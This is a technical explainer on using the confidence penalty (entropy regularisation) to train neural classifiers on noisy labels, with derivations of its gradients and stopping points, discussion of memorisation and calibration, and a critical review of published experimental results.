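# Maximum-entropy regularisation for training classifiers on noisy labels

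## Noisy labels, cross-entropy and overconfident networks

Maximum-entropy regularisation trains a classifier to spread its predicted probabilities over several classes instead of putting nearly all the probability on one. The form treated here, the confidence penalty, adds a term to the training loss that rewards such predictions. One reason to use it is label noise, meaning that some training examples are labelled with the wrong class. Label noise is hard to avoid because annotators confuse similar classes, and labels collected automatically from the web inherit the errors of their source pages. A large neural network that trains long enough on such data eventually reproduces the errors, often with confidence close to 100%.

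### From scores to a training loss

A classifier, in this setting, is a neural network that takes an input such as a photograph and computes one raw score z_i for each of C classes. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of about two thirds.

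Training compares these probabilities with a target, usually a one-hot label, which gives probability one to the class the annotator chose and zero to the rest. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between a target q and a prediction p as −Σ q_i log p_i, with natural logarithms. With a one-hot label, only the term for the labelled class y remains, so the loss is −log p_y. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph is labelled "cat" and 1.41 if it is labelled "dog".

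Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. The example prediction has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of log 3 = 1.10. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i), measures how far p is from q. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. Cross-entropy equals H(q) + KL(q‖p), so it equals the KL divergence when the label q is one-hot and H(q) is therefore zero. The divergence of a prediction from the uniform distribution u is KL(p‖u) = log C − H(p), or 0.27 in the example, so raising a prediction's entropy reduces its divergence from uniform.

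Cross-entropy on a one-hot label has an awkward property: no finite set of logits minimises it. Dividing through by exp(z_y) gives

−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

Every exponential in the sum is positive, so the loss stays above zero however large the logits are, and it always falls when the labelled class's logit rises relative to the others. Doubling the logits in the example, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the probability of "cat" to 0.867 and cuts the loss to 0.14. Multiplying the original logits by ten raises the probability to 0.99995. The slope of the loss with respect to z_i is p_i − 1 for the labelled class and p_i for each other class. These slopes are all zero only if the labelled class has a probability of exactly one, which softmax cannot produce, so no logits minimise the loss. Training stops because the slopes have become tiny or the time has run out.

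This argument also applies when the label is wrong. If a photograph shows a cat but is labelled "dog", the loss still pushes the predicted probability of "dog" towards one.

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes. If a thousand copies of one photograph came with 600 "cat" labels and 400 "dog" labels, the best prediction would be 0.6 and 0.4, which finite logits can produce. But a training set normally holds each photograph once, with one label. How a network responds to a wrong label then depends on whether it has the capacity to fit that photograph individually.

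### How labels go wrong

The standard description of label errors is a noise transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) writes this entry as T_ij(X), since the probability may also depend on the input X.

Symmetric noise spreads wrong labels evenly across the other classes. With C classes and noise rate ρ, a label stays the same with probability 1 − ρ and changes to each of the other C − 1 classes with probability ρ/(C − 1). With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, a cat keeps its label 60% of the time and receives each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time. Asymmetric noise favours particular confusions. In the simplest version, each class is confused with only one other, so at the same noise rate 60% of cats are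 labelled "cat" and 40% "dog". The share of wrong labels is the same, but a single wrong label is now much closer in frequency to the right one. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists the pairs that experimenters commonly use, including bird and aeroplane, and the handwritten digits 3 and 8.

Instance-dependent noise varies between inputs, even within a class. For example, a blurred photo of a cat is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Researchers can simulate this noise by using the mistakes of networks trained on clean data as noisy labels, though Li and Zhu object that this reproduces machine errors rather than human ones.

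A published noise rate ρ can overstate the share of wrong labels. Some experimenters draw the replacement label from all C classes, including the true one, so only ρ(C − 1)/C of the labels are actually wrong. With ten classes, "40% noise" then means 36% wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) treats this scheme and the one that excludes the true class as separate noise models.

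Four datasets supply most of the measurements:

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses.
- CIFAR-N is the CIFAR training images with fresh labels from workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three of its label sets for CIFAR-10, named aggregate, random-1 and worst, are wrong for 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2% of the images, and the set for CIFAR-100 is wrong for 40.2%.
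- Clothing1M has a million training images from shopping websites in 14 classes, with labels taken from the surrounding text. An estimated 38.5% are wrong.

Human errors look much more like the asymmetric and instance-dependent models than the symmetric one. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of the wrong human labels for CIFAR-100 name a class from the correct superclass, such as one kind of tree for another. If errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about 4% would fall in the correct superclass. Symmetric noise is still the most common test because it is easy to generate and analyse.

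### Memorisation and early learning

The modern discussion starts with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result, without adjusting any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Since random labels bear no relation to the images, the network could only have stored them case by case. Fitting a wrong training label, so that the network predicts that label for the example, is called memorisation. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted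 the whole training set when only some of the labels were corrupted, at every noise level, and test error climbed towards 90% as the noise increased.

Zhang and colleagues also tested common regularisers, techniques meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, did not stop Inception from fitting random CIFAR-10 labels, although it did stop the older AlexNet. They concluded that explicit regularisation often improves accuracy somewhat but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise to new data. This is a reason for caution about trying to solve label noise by adding a term to the loss.

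A year later, in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined how networks reach that end state. They randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training data and tracked accuracy on clean validation images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted much of the training set, then declined. The networks first learned patterns shared by many examples, and later the arbitrary labels. Arpit and colleagues were also more hopeful about regularisers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, sharply reduced how well a network fitted random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a regulariser can greatly slow memorisation without preventing it, which makes the length of training important.

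Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, gave the first phase its usual name, early learning, and measured it on individual examples. They trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random (by their formula, the inclusive kind of noise). They then sorted the mislabelled training images by whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label or something else. At first it predicted the true class for many of them, but later it predicted the wrong label for almost all of them. Depth is not the cause, because they also proved that both phases occur in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples.

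Newer measurements fit the pattern, though less closely when the noise is heavy. Baygorrea and Gomes trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked a score that is zero for uniform and fully certain predictions and positive in between. At noise rates up to 40%, the average score peaked before the networks began to memorise wrong labels. At higher rates, it peaked during memorisation, close to the epoch (pass through the training data) when mean training confidence reached about 0.6.

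Early learning is best treated as a strong but not universal tendency in ordinary training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted noisy labels faster than clean ones from the first epochs on arithmetic tasks, with a similar result on MNIST. Both experiments used full-batch training, where each update uses the entire training set. Batch size cannot fully explain the results, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues also concerns full-batch gradient descent.

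Most practitioners in 2026 start from a pretrained network, but wrong labels still do harm if training runs long enough. Li, Fan and colleagues took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the transformer ViT-S and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T, and fine-tuned them with plain cross-entropy. On the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, the predictions of ViT-S after two epochs differed from 39.5% of the training labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong, which is close to ideal. After 40 epochs they differed from only 0.6%. The network had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy was 72.1%, against 98.4% for the same recipe on clean labels.

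Noisy labels can reduce accuracy even when the pretrained network is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on its outputs. Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this setup with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*. With EfficientNet-B0, 40% symmetric noise cut test accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0% at the software's default settings. A stronger penalty on the classifier's weights restored most of the loss, raising accuracy to 85.9%, but tuning it required validation images with clean labels.

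*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) found that pretraining networks on the images without labels raised accuracy at every noise level on both CIFAR datasets. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the pretrained language model BERT also fitted clean patterns first and memorised later. In the studies it reviews, methods that update only a small part of a model resisted noise better than full fine-tuning.

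### Confidence that accuracy does not support

The other half of the subject concerns the probabilities themselves. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. An overconfident network is right less often than its confidence implies, an underconfident one more often. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins B_m by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

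ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

If one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and a second holds the other 400, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence can produce the same value.

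Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard concern. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than a small network of 1990s design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the small network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. They explain that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. It is then also too confident on new images, which it classifies correctly less often.

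Overconfidence is no longer universal. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models, including ConvNeXt, tend to be underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes miscalibration as usually running towards overconfidence. These can both be true because the newer image models are heavily pretrained and regularised, while many other networks are not. A training term that lowers confidence would worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident.

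Label noise can thus make a network predict the wrong class or make it too confident in its predictions. These problems often occur together, but they need not. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the same test images. The two problems also have different remedies. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive constant, changes every confidence but not the predicted classes. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, but no such rescaling after training could recover the 26 points of accuracy that ViT-S lost to the worst human labels.

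## The entropy term and where it stops the probabilities

Unlike temperature scaling, the confidence penalty acts during training, so it can change the predicted classes as well as the confidence. It also gives the loss a minimum at finite logits, which cross-entropy on a one-hot label lacks. The prediction's confidence at that minimum depends on the penalty's strength β and the number of classes C.

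### The objective and its gradient

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract the entropy of the prediction, multiplied by β, from the usual loss. For an example with label y, the objective is

L = −log p_y − βH(p)

Setting β to zero gives plain cross-entropy. Since H(p) = log C − KL(p‖u), subtracting βH(p) has the same effect on training as adding β times the prediction's KL divergence from the uniform distribution u. Label smoothing uses the same divergence with p and u swapped. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 and the label "cat", the cross-entropy is 0.41 and the entropy is 0.83, so with β = 1 the loss is −0.42. Negative training losses are normal with this objective.

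The slope of L with respect to each logit shows what a training step does. Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must sum to one:

∂p_j/∂z_i = p_j(1[i=j] − p_i)

Here 1[i=j] equals one when i and j are the same class and zero otherwise. The slope of the entropy with respect to p_j is −log p_j − 1. Multiplying the two slopes and summing over j gives

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i(log p_i + H)

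The −1 drops out because the probabilities sum to one. Adding the slope of cross-entropy, which is p_i − 1[i=y], gives the full gradient:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1[i=y] + βp_i(log p_i + H)

In the last term, −log p_i measures how surprising class i would be under the prediction, and H is the average surprise. The penalty raises the logits of classes that are more surprising than average and lowers the logits of those that are less surprising. The factor p_i makes the effect small for classes with almost no probability. In the example, with β = 1, the slopes are as follows.

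| | Cat (label) | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Slope of cross-entropy | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.283 | −0.141 | −0.142 |
| Total | −0.052 | 0.104 | −0.052 |

Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope. The logit for "cat" still rises, but only about a sixth as fast as it would under cross-entropy alone. The logit for "dog" falls less than half as fast. The logit for "horse" now rises, although "horse" is a wrong answer, because it has the lowest probability.

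### Origins in physics and reinforcement learning

Pereyra and colleagues trace the idea to the maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose, among all the probability distributions that agree with what one knows, the one with the largest entropy, since any other would build in an assumption that the evidence does not support. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. In supervised learning, the principle leads to the maximum-likelihood fit of a log-linear model, a classifier whose logits are linear in the input features. Pereyra and colleagues also cite a 1996 precedent, in which David Miller and colleagues trained small neural networks with an entropy term whose weight changed slowly during training. The benefit shrank quickly once a network had more than eight hidden units.

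The entropy term comes more directly from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its policy is a set of probabilities for the available actions, often a softmax over logits. If the policy puts nearly all the probability on one mediocre action too early, the program keeps repeating that action and never finds a better one. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested a learning rule that also maximised entropy, and found that it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the policy's entropy, weighted by β, to the objective of a deep network. They report that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on a poor deterministic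 policy.

A classifier does not need to explore, because every training example has a label. Pereyra and colleagues therefore use the same term to limit overfitting instead. This difference in purpose affects when the penalty should be strong and is why they propose variants of it.

### The stopping point for a single example

Suppose that training can adjust the logits of one example without affecting any other. At the minimum of L every slope is zero. For a class other than the label, the slope is p_i(1 + β(log p_i + H)), which is zero only if

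log p_i = −H − 1/β

The right-hand side is the same for every such class, so all the wrong classes have equal probability. Let q be the probability of the label. Each other class then has (1 − q)/(C − 1). The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the labelled class leads every other class by

m = log(q(C − 1)/(1 − q))

With the other classes equal, log q + H simplifies to (1 − q)m, and the slope for the labelled class becomes

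∂L/∂z_y = (1 − q)(βqm − 1)

This is zero at finite logits only when βqm = 1. The product qm is negative when m is negative, and it rises from zero without limit as m increases from zero, so each β has exactly one solution. That solution is the global minimum because −log p_y and −H(p) are convex functions of the probabilities.

The equation can't be solved in elementary functions, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table gives the resulting probability of the label.

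| β | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The same β therefore has very different effects on different datasets. With ten classes, β = 0.1 barely limits the label's predicted probability, while β = 1 keeps it below one half. With more classes, the probability stops at a lower value, because spreading the remainder over more classes gives more entropy.

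The labelled class still remains the most probable, however strong the penalty. Because q is less than one, its lead m is always greater than 1/β. With ten classes, the lead falls from about 10 at β = 0.1 to about 2.1 at β = 1. The same is true when the label is wrong, so if an example's logits can move freely, the wrong class ends up most probable, though with less confidence than it would have without the penalty.

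The equal split among the other classes agrees with Jaynes's principle, since it has the highest entropy of any distribution that gives the label probability q. It fits less well with Pereyra and colleagues' motivation for the penalty. They argue that the small probabilities of wrong classes carry knowledge. When shown a BMW, a network that gives "Audi" one chance in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion is better than a network that does the reverse. The optimum for a single free example gives "Audi" and "carrot" the same probability. Any such knowledge that remains under the penalty must come from the network's shared parameters, which make similar inputs produce similar outputs.

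Those shared parameters also limit where the calculation applies. A step that changes one photograph's logits also changes those of similar photographs, whose labels may differ. The formula gives the final predictions of a network with enough capacity and training time to fit each example separately, which are the conditions under which networks memorise wrong labels. Earlier in training, or in a smaller network, predictions may be far from those values.

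### A bounded penalty with a fading gradient

Entropy lies between zero and log C, so the penalty can change the loss on an example by at most β log C. With ten classes and β = 1, the limit is 2.3. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a prediction gives the label a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is 13.8, six times the most that the penalty can contribute. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, prove that the entropy penalty stays finite even when a prediction gives some classes a probability of exactly zero, whereas the label smoothing penalty becomes infinite.

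The penalty −βH(p) is convex in the probabilities but not in the logits, because it never exceeds zero and a convex function defined for all logits cannot have an upper bound unless it is constant. Plain cross-entropy is convex in the logits, but adding the penalty makes the complete loss non-convex. As the labelled class's lead grows past the optimum, the loss climbs back towards zero and levels off, whereas a convex function would keep climbing. The non-convexity matters little in a deep network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters anyway. For a single free example, it creates plateaus but no false minima.

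When a prediction saturates, meaning that one class takes nearly all the probability, the penalty reaches a plateau where its gradient is close to zero. With the other classes equal, the penalty's slope for the leading class is βq(1 − q)m, where q and m now refer to that class. For ten classes and β = 1, this slope peaks at 0.64 when q is about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at q = 0.9, 0.07 at q = 0.99 and 0.001 at q = 0.9999. The penalty is therefore weakest on the most confident predictions, which it is meant to prevent. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero.

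If the leading class is the labelled one, the slope of cross-entropy shrinks even faster. At q = 0.9999 it is only 0.0001, about an eleventh of the penalty's slope. The ratio of the penalty's slope to that of cross-entropy is βqm, which keeps growing with the lead, so the penalty always outweighs cross-entropy eventually and returns the prediction to its stopping point. With plain gradient descent, though, the return from deep saturation is slow, so it is easier to prevent overconfidence than to correct it.

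The entropy penalty speeds up training near the stopping point. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) compared reinforcement learning with and without an entropy term, using exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every situation. Without the term, the gap to the best achievable reward shrinks as 1/t after t steps, the fastest rate possible for that method. With the term, the method converges exponentially, but to the optimum of the modified objective rather than the original one. A single training example behaves similarly if its logits can be adjusted freely. Under plain cross-entropy, the labelled class's logit lead over the other classes grows only as log t, because each step is smaller than the last. With the penalty, the loss has a minimum at a finite lead, and the remaining error shrinks by a roughly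 constant factor per step once the prediction is close to that minimum.

### Penalties that start late or stop early

In reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus is most useful early in training, when it prevents the policy from settling too soon. Pereyra and colleagues note that supervised training requires the reverse: fast convergence at first and protection against overfitting towards the end. They propose two ways to achieve this.

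One option is to anneal the penalty, raising β gradually during training so that the penalty is weak at first and strong near convergence. While β is small, the gradient is almost that of cross-entropy. As β rises, the stopping point for each example's probability falls from nearly one. The schedule seems well suited to noisy labels, since networks usually learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, but Pereyra and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

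The other is to penalise only those predictions whose entropy falls below a threshold Γ. Their paper prints the extra term as −β max(0, Γ − H(p)). With that minus sign, the loss would reward a prediction for moving further below the threshold, the opposite of the stated purpose. The term needs a plus:

L = −log p_y + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

When the entropy is above Γ, the maximum is zero and the loss is just the cross-entropy. When the entropy is below Γ, the extra term is βΓ − βH(p), which has the same gradient as the ordinary penalty. Untrained networks usually give spread-out predictions, so the penalty starts to apply to each example when training makes the network's prediction confident enough for its entropy to fall below Γ.

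The threshold also changes the stopping point. With ten classes and β = 1, the ordinary penalty would stop the label's probability at 0.48, where the entropy is 1.84. With a threshold of Γ = 1, cross-entropy acts alone until the entropy falls to 1, at a probability of about 0.78. Beyond that point the penalty outweighs cross-entropy, so the prediction stays there. In general, a free prediction settles at either the threshold or the ordinary stopping point, whichever is more confident. This lets a user combine a strong penalty with a high permitted confidence, which a single β cannot provide.

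In initial experiments, Pereyra and colleagues found that training converged faster with the threshold. They still concentrated on the plain penalty, because in most cases it performed about as well without a second setting to tune.

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, apply a similar idea directly to the logits. They observe that the confidence penalty and label smoothing both push the distances between the largest logit and the others towards zero, where all classes are equally likely. Their alternative penalises a distance only when it exceeds a margin, in proportion to the excess. They argue that the existing penalties push constantly towards the uninformative uniform prediction. That description fits the linear penalty in their illustration better than it fits the entropy term, whose slope vanishes both at large distances and near the uniform distribution.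 Their broader point still applies to the plain confidence penalty, which lowers the confidence of every non-uniform prediction, including moderate ones.

### Results on ordinary labels

Pereyra and colleagues tested the penalty on standard datasets without deliberately corrupting the labels. The results therefore measure how well it works as a general regulariser, and give little direct evidence about how it handles label noise. The team chose β for each task by trying several values on validation data.

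| Task and measure | Chosen β | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, test error | 1 | 1.28% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 without augmentation, test error | 0.1 | 7.04% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank, test perplexity | 2 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU, no dropout | 2.5 | 21.24 | 22.52 |
| English–German translation, BLEU, with dropout | 2.5 | 23.41 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error rate | 1 | 23.2% | 22.0% |

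On MNIST, Pereyra and colleagues replaced dropout with the penalty in a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the reported ranges, ±0.06 points for each figure, just overlap. The effect on the predicted probabilities was much clearer, since nearly all of them were close to zero or one on validation images with dropout, while the penalty spread them out. The network also converged faster than the one with dropout and had smaller gradients during training. Pereyra and colleagues suggest this is because a confident prediction on a misclassified example produces a large gradient, and the penalty makes such predictions rarer.

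The strength chosen for MNIST, β = 1, is surprisingly high. At that strength a free prediction among ten classes stops at a probability of 0.48, yet the network classified 98.8% of test digits correctly. A network that gave its predictions on new digits probabilities near 0.48 would be severely underconfident, but its error rate would not show this. Pereyra and colleagues selected β by task performance and did not report calibration.

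The CIFAR-10 experiment used a 40-layer densely connected convolutional network that already had dropout. The improvement of 0.27 percentage points is 27 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper gives no figure for variation between training runs. The chosen β of 0.1 was the smallest of the five values tried, so a weaker penalty might have done as well or better. The restriction at this β is mild, since a free prediction can still reach a probability of 0.9996.

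Pereyra and colleagues found even this small gain only when they trained without data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the images. With augmentation, neither the penalty nor the other regularisers they tried, including dropout, improved the results. This matters in practice because most image classifiers are trained with augmentation. Augmentation may already have removed the overfitting that the penalty would otherwise have reduced, at least when the labels are mostly correct.

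The largest gain came in language modelling. The Penn Treebank task is to predict each next word of a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so lower is better. The penalty reduced perplexity by 3.7 points in a recurrent network that already used heavy dropout, while label smoothing reduced it by 1.8. Because perplexity depends on the probabilities, this means that penalising confident predictions in training improved the probabilities on new text. Next words are also hard to predict. A perplexity of 74.7 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.3% for the correct word, whereas with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and β = 2 the penalty would stop a free prediction at about 7%. A strong penalty can therefore still allow good predictions on this task.

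BLEU measures translation quality by overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better. In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, the penalty added 1.3 points to a system without dropout and nothing to the same system with dropout. They tried only three strengths, β = 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Meister and colleagues considered that search too coarse and ran a finer one on other translation datasets. Their best strengths were 0.28, 0.76 and 0.95, all far below 2.5, and the gains over training without an entropy term were 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2 points, about the same as with well-tuned label smoothing. The poor result with dropout may therefore reflect the choice of β, although the two studies used different networks and language directions.

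The speech results are more convincing than those on images. On TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, the penalty cut the phoneme error rate by 1.2 points, where each average over five runs had a standard error of 0.4 points. On recordings of text from the *Wall Street Journal*, it reduced the word error rate from 14.2% to 12.7%, though label smoothing reduced it further, to 11.3%. The network's output for this second task included tokens that never occur as labels, such as the marker for the start of a sequence. Pereyra and colleagues had to exclude them because the penalty raises the logit of any token that is more surprising than average, even one that can never be correct.

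Later uses of the penalty do not always compute the same quantity. Jimeno Yepes (2018), in *Confidence penalty, annealing Gaussian noise and zoneout for biLSTM-CRF networks*, applied it to finding names of people and places in text, where the network assigns a probability to each possible sequence of tags. Summing over all the sequences seemed to require too much computation, so he kept only the term for the correct one. With P as the probability of the correct sequence, the objective to maximise is log P − βP log P. At β = 1, his best setting, this equals (1 − P) log P, which is highest when P is exactly one, so the simplified term does not limit confidence at that strength. The small gains in F1 score, from 91.03 to 91.19 for English and from 86.16 to 86.47 for Spanish, are therefore not evidence for stopping probabilities short of one.

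## What happens to a mislabelled example during training

The stopping point for a single example is the same whether its label is right or wrong. The confidence penalty can therefore help with label noise only through what happens before that point and through how training on one example affects predictions for others.

### One wrong label, step by step

Suppose a photograph belongs to class 1 of three classes but is labelled as class 2, and β = 1. Early in training, the network has learned enough from other photographs to give class 1 a probability of 0.90. Much later, it has memorised the wrong label and gives class 2 a probability of 0.90. The table gives the slope of the loss with respect to each logit at both points. A positive slope means that the logit falls.

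| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 (label) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early learning: probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slope of cross-entropy | 0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.26 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Total | 1.16 | −1.08 | −0.08 |
| After memorisation: probability | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Slope of cross-entropy | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Slope of the penalty | −0.13 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
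| Total | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

In the early phase, both parts of the loss lower the logit of the true class and raise the logit of the wrong label. The network is confident and right, but the penalty depends only on its confidence, and it adds 29% to the downward push on the true class. If the three logits could move freely from this starting point, the logit of the wrong label would reach that of the true class about a fifth sooner with the penalty than without it. Annealing β would remove most of this unwanted push.

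The penalty starts to oppose the wrong label once the true class and the wrong label have tied, because it always reduces the lead of the most probable class. When the wrong label's probability is 0.90, the penalty's slope of 0.26 outweighs the −0.10 from cross-entropy, and the label's logit falls. The prediction settles with the wrong label at 0.68 and both the true class and the unrelated class 3 at 0.16. The wrong label still ranks first, as it does at any β.

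### The penalty does not depend on the true class

The loss depends only on the label and the prediction, not on the true class. Suppose the network gives a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog a probability of 0.90 of being a cat. The loss has the same slopes for this photograph as for a cat mislabelled "dog" that receives the same prediction. Training therefore pushes both predictions in the same direction, which corrects a mistake on the dog but creates one on the cat. Changing β cannot make the loss treat the two examples differently.

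In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2021) make a similar point by rewriting the penalty as a change to the training target. They weight the cross-entropy by 1 − ε and the entropy by ε, so their ε corresponds to β = ε/(1 − ε). The target is then 1 − ε times the one-hot label, minus ε times the network's own prediction. For the mislabelled photograph early in training, with ε = 0.5 (that is, β = 1), the target is (−0.45, 0.475, −0.025). These are not probabilities, but the largest entry still belongs to the wrong label. This holds for any prediction as long as ε is at most one half, the highest value they tried. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty relaxes the labels but cannot correct them.

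If the penalty still improves the predicted classes, the single-example calculation cannot explain why. The mislabelled photograph shares the network's parameters with correctly labelled ones, and training on those can keep its prediction from moving to the wrong label. The network may also lack the capacity to fit every label, or training may end before it has done so. For ordinary cross-entropy, experiments and proofs have established that shared parameters and short training protect against wrong labels, at least in common settings. The evidence for limited capacity is more mixed. A few measurements support the idea that the entropy penalty strengthens any of these protections, but it is largely conjecture.

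### How wrong labels come to dominate the gradient

Liu and colleagues explain memorisation by the size of each example's contribution to the gradient. The gradient is the average, over all examples, of the product of two factors. The first is how the logits change with the parameters. The second is the prediction minus the one-hot label, p − y, which is the slope of cross-entropy in the table above and the only factor that depends on the label.

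At the start of training, p − y is of similar size for every example. Most labels are right, so the average update favours features that separate the true classes. As the network learns those features, p − y shrinks towards zero for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 photographs are labelled correctly, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 for all 1,000. Each correctly labelled photograph pushes its true class's logit up with a slope of 0.01, or 6 in total. Each of the 400 mislabelled photographs pushes its true class's logit down with a slope of 0.99, or 396 in total, so the mislabelled photographs now supply nearly all of the gradient.

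Updates from mislabelled examples need not undo what the network has learned. In the linear model that Liu and colleagues analyse, one direction separates the two true classes, and the gradient later turns towards directions at right angles to it. With enough dimensions, the classifier can use those directions to fit each wrong label individually. They prove that in this model, correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient as early learning proceeds, while mislabelled ones contribute more. They observed the same change in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

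*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that early learning and memorisation also occur in a small convolutional network trained on two classes. Each input has one patch with a pattern shared by its class and another with random values unique to that input. At the end of the first stage of training, the network predicts the true class for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Later, the random patch outweighs the shared pattern for a fixed fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network predicts their wrong labels. The paper also proves a lower limit on the resulting test error, but it assumes that test inputs reuse the random patches from training, which makes memorisation unusually harmful.

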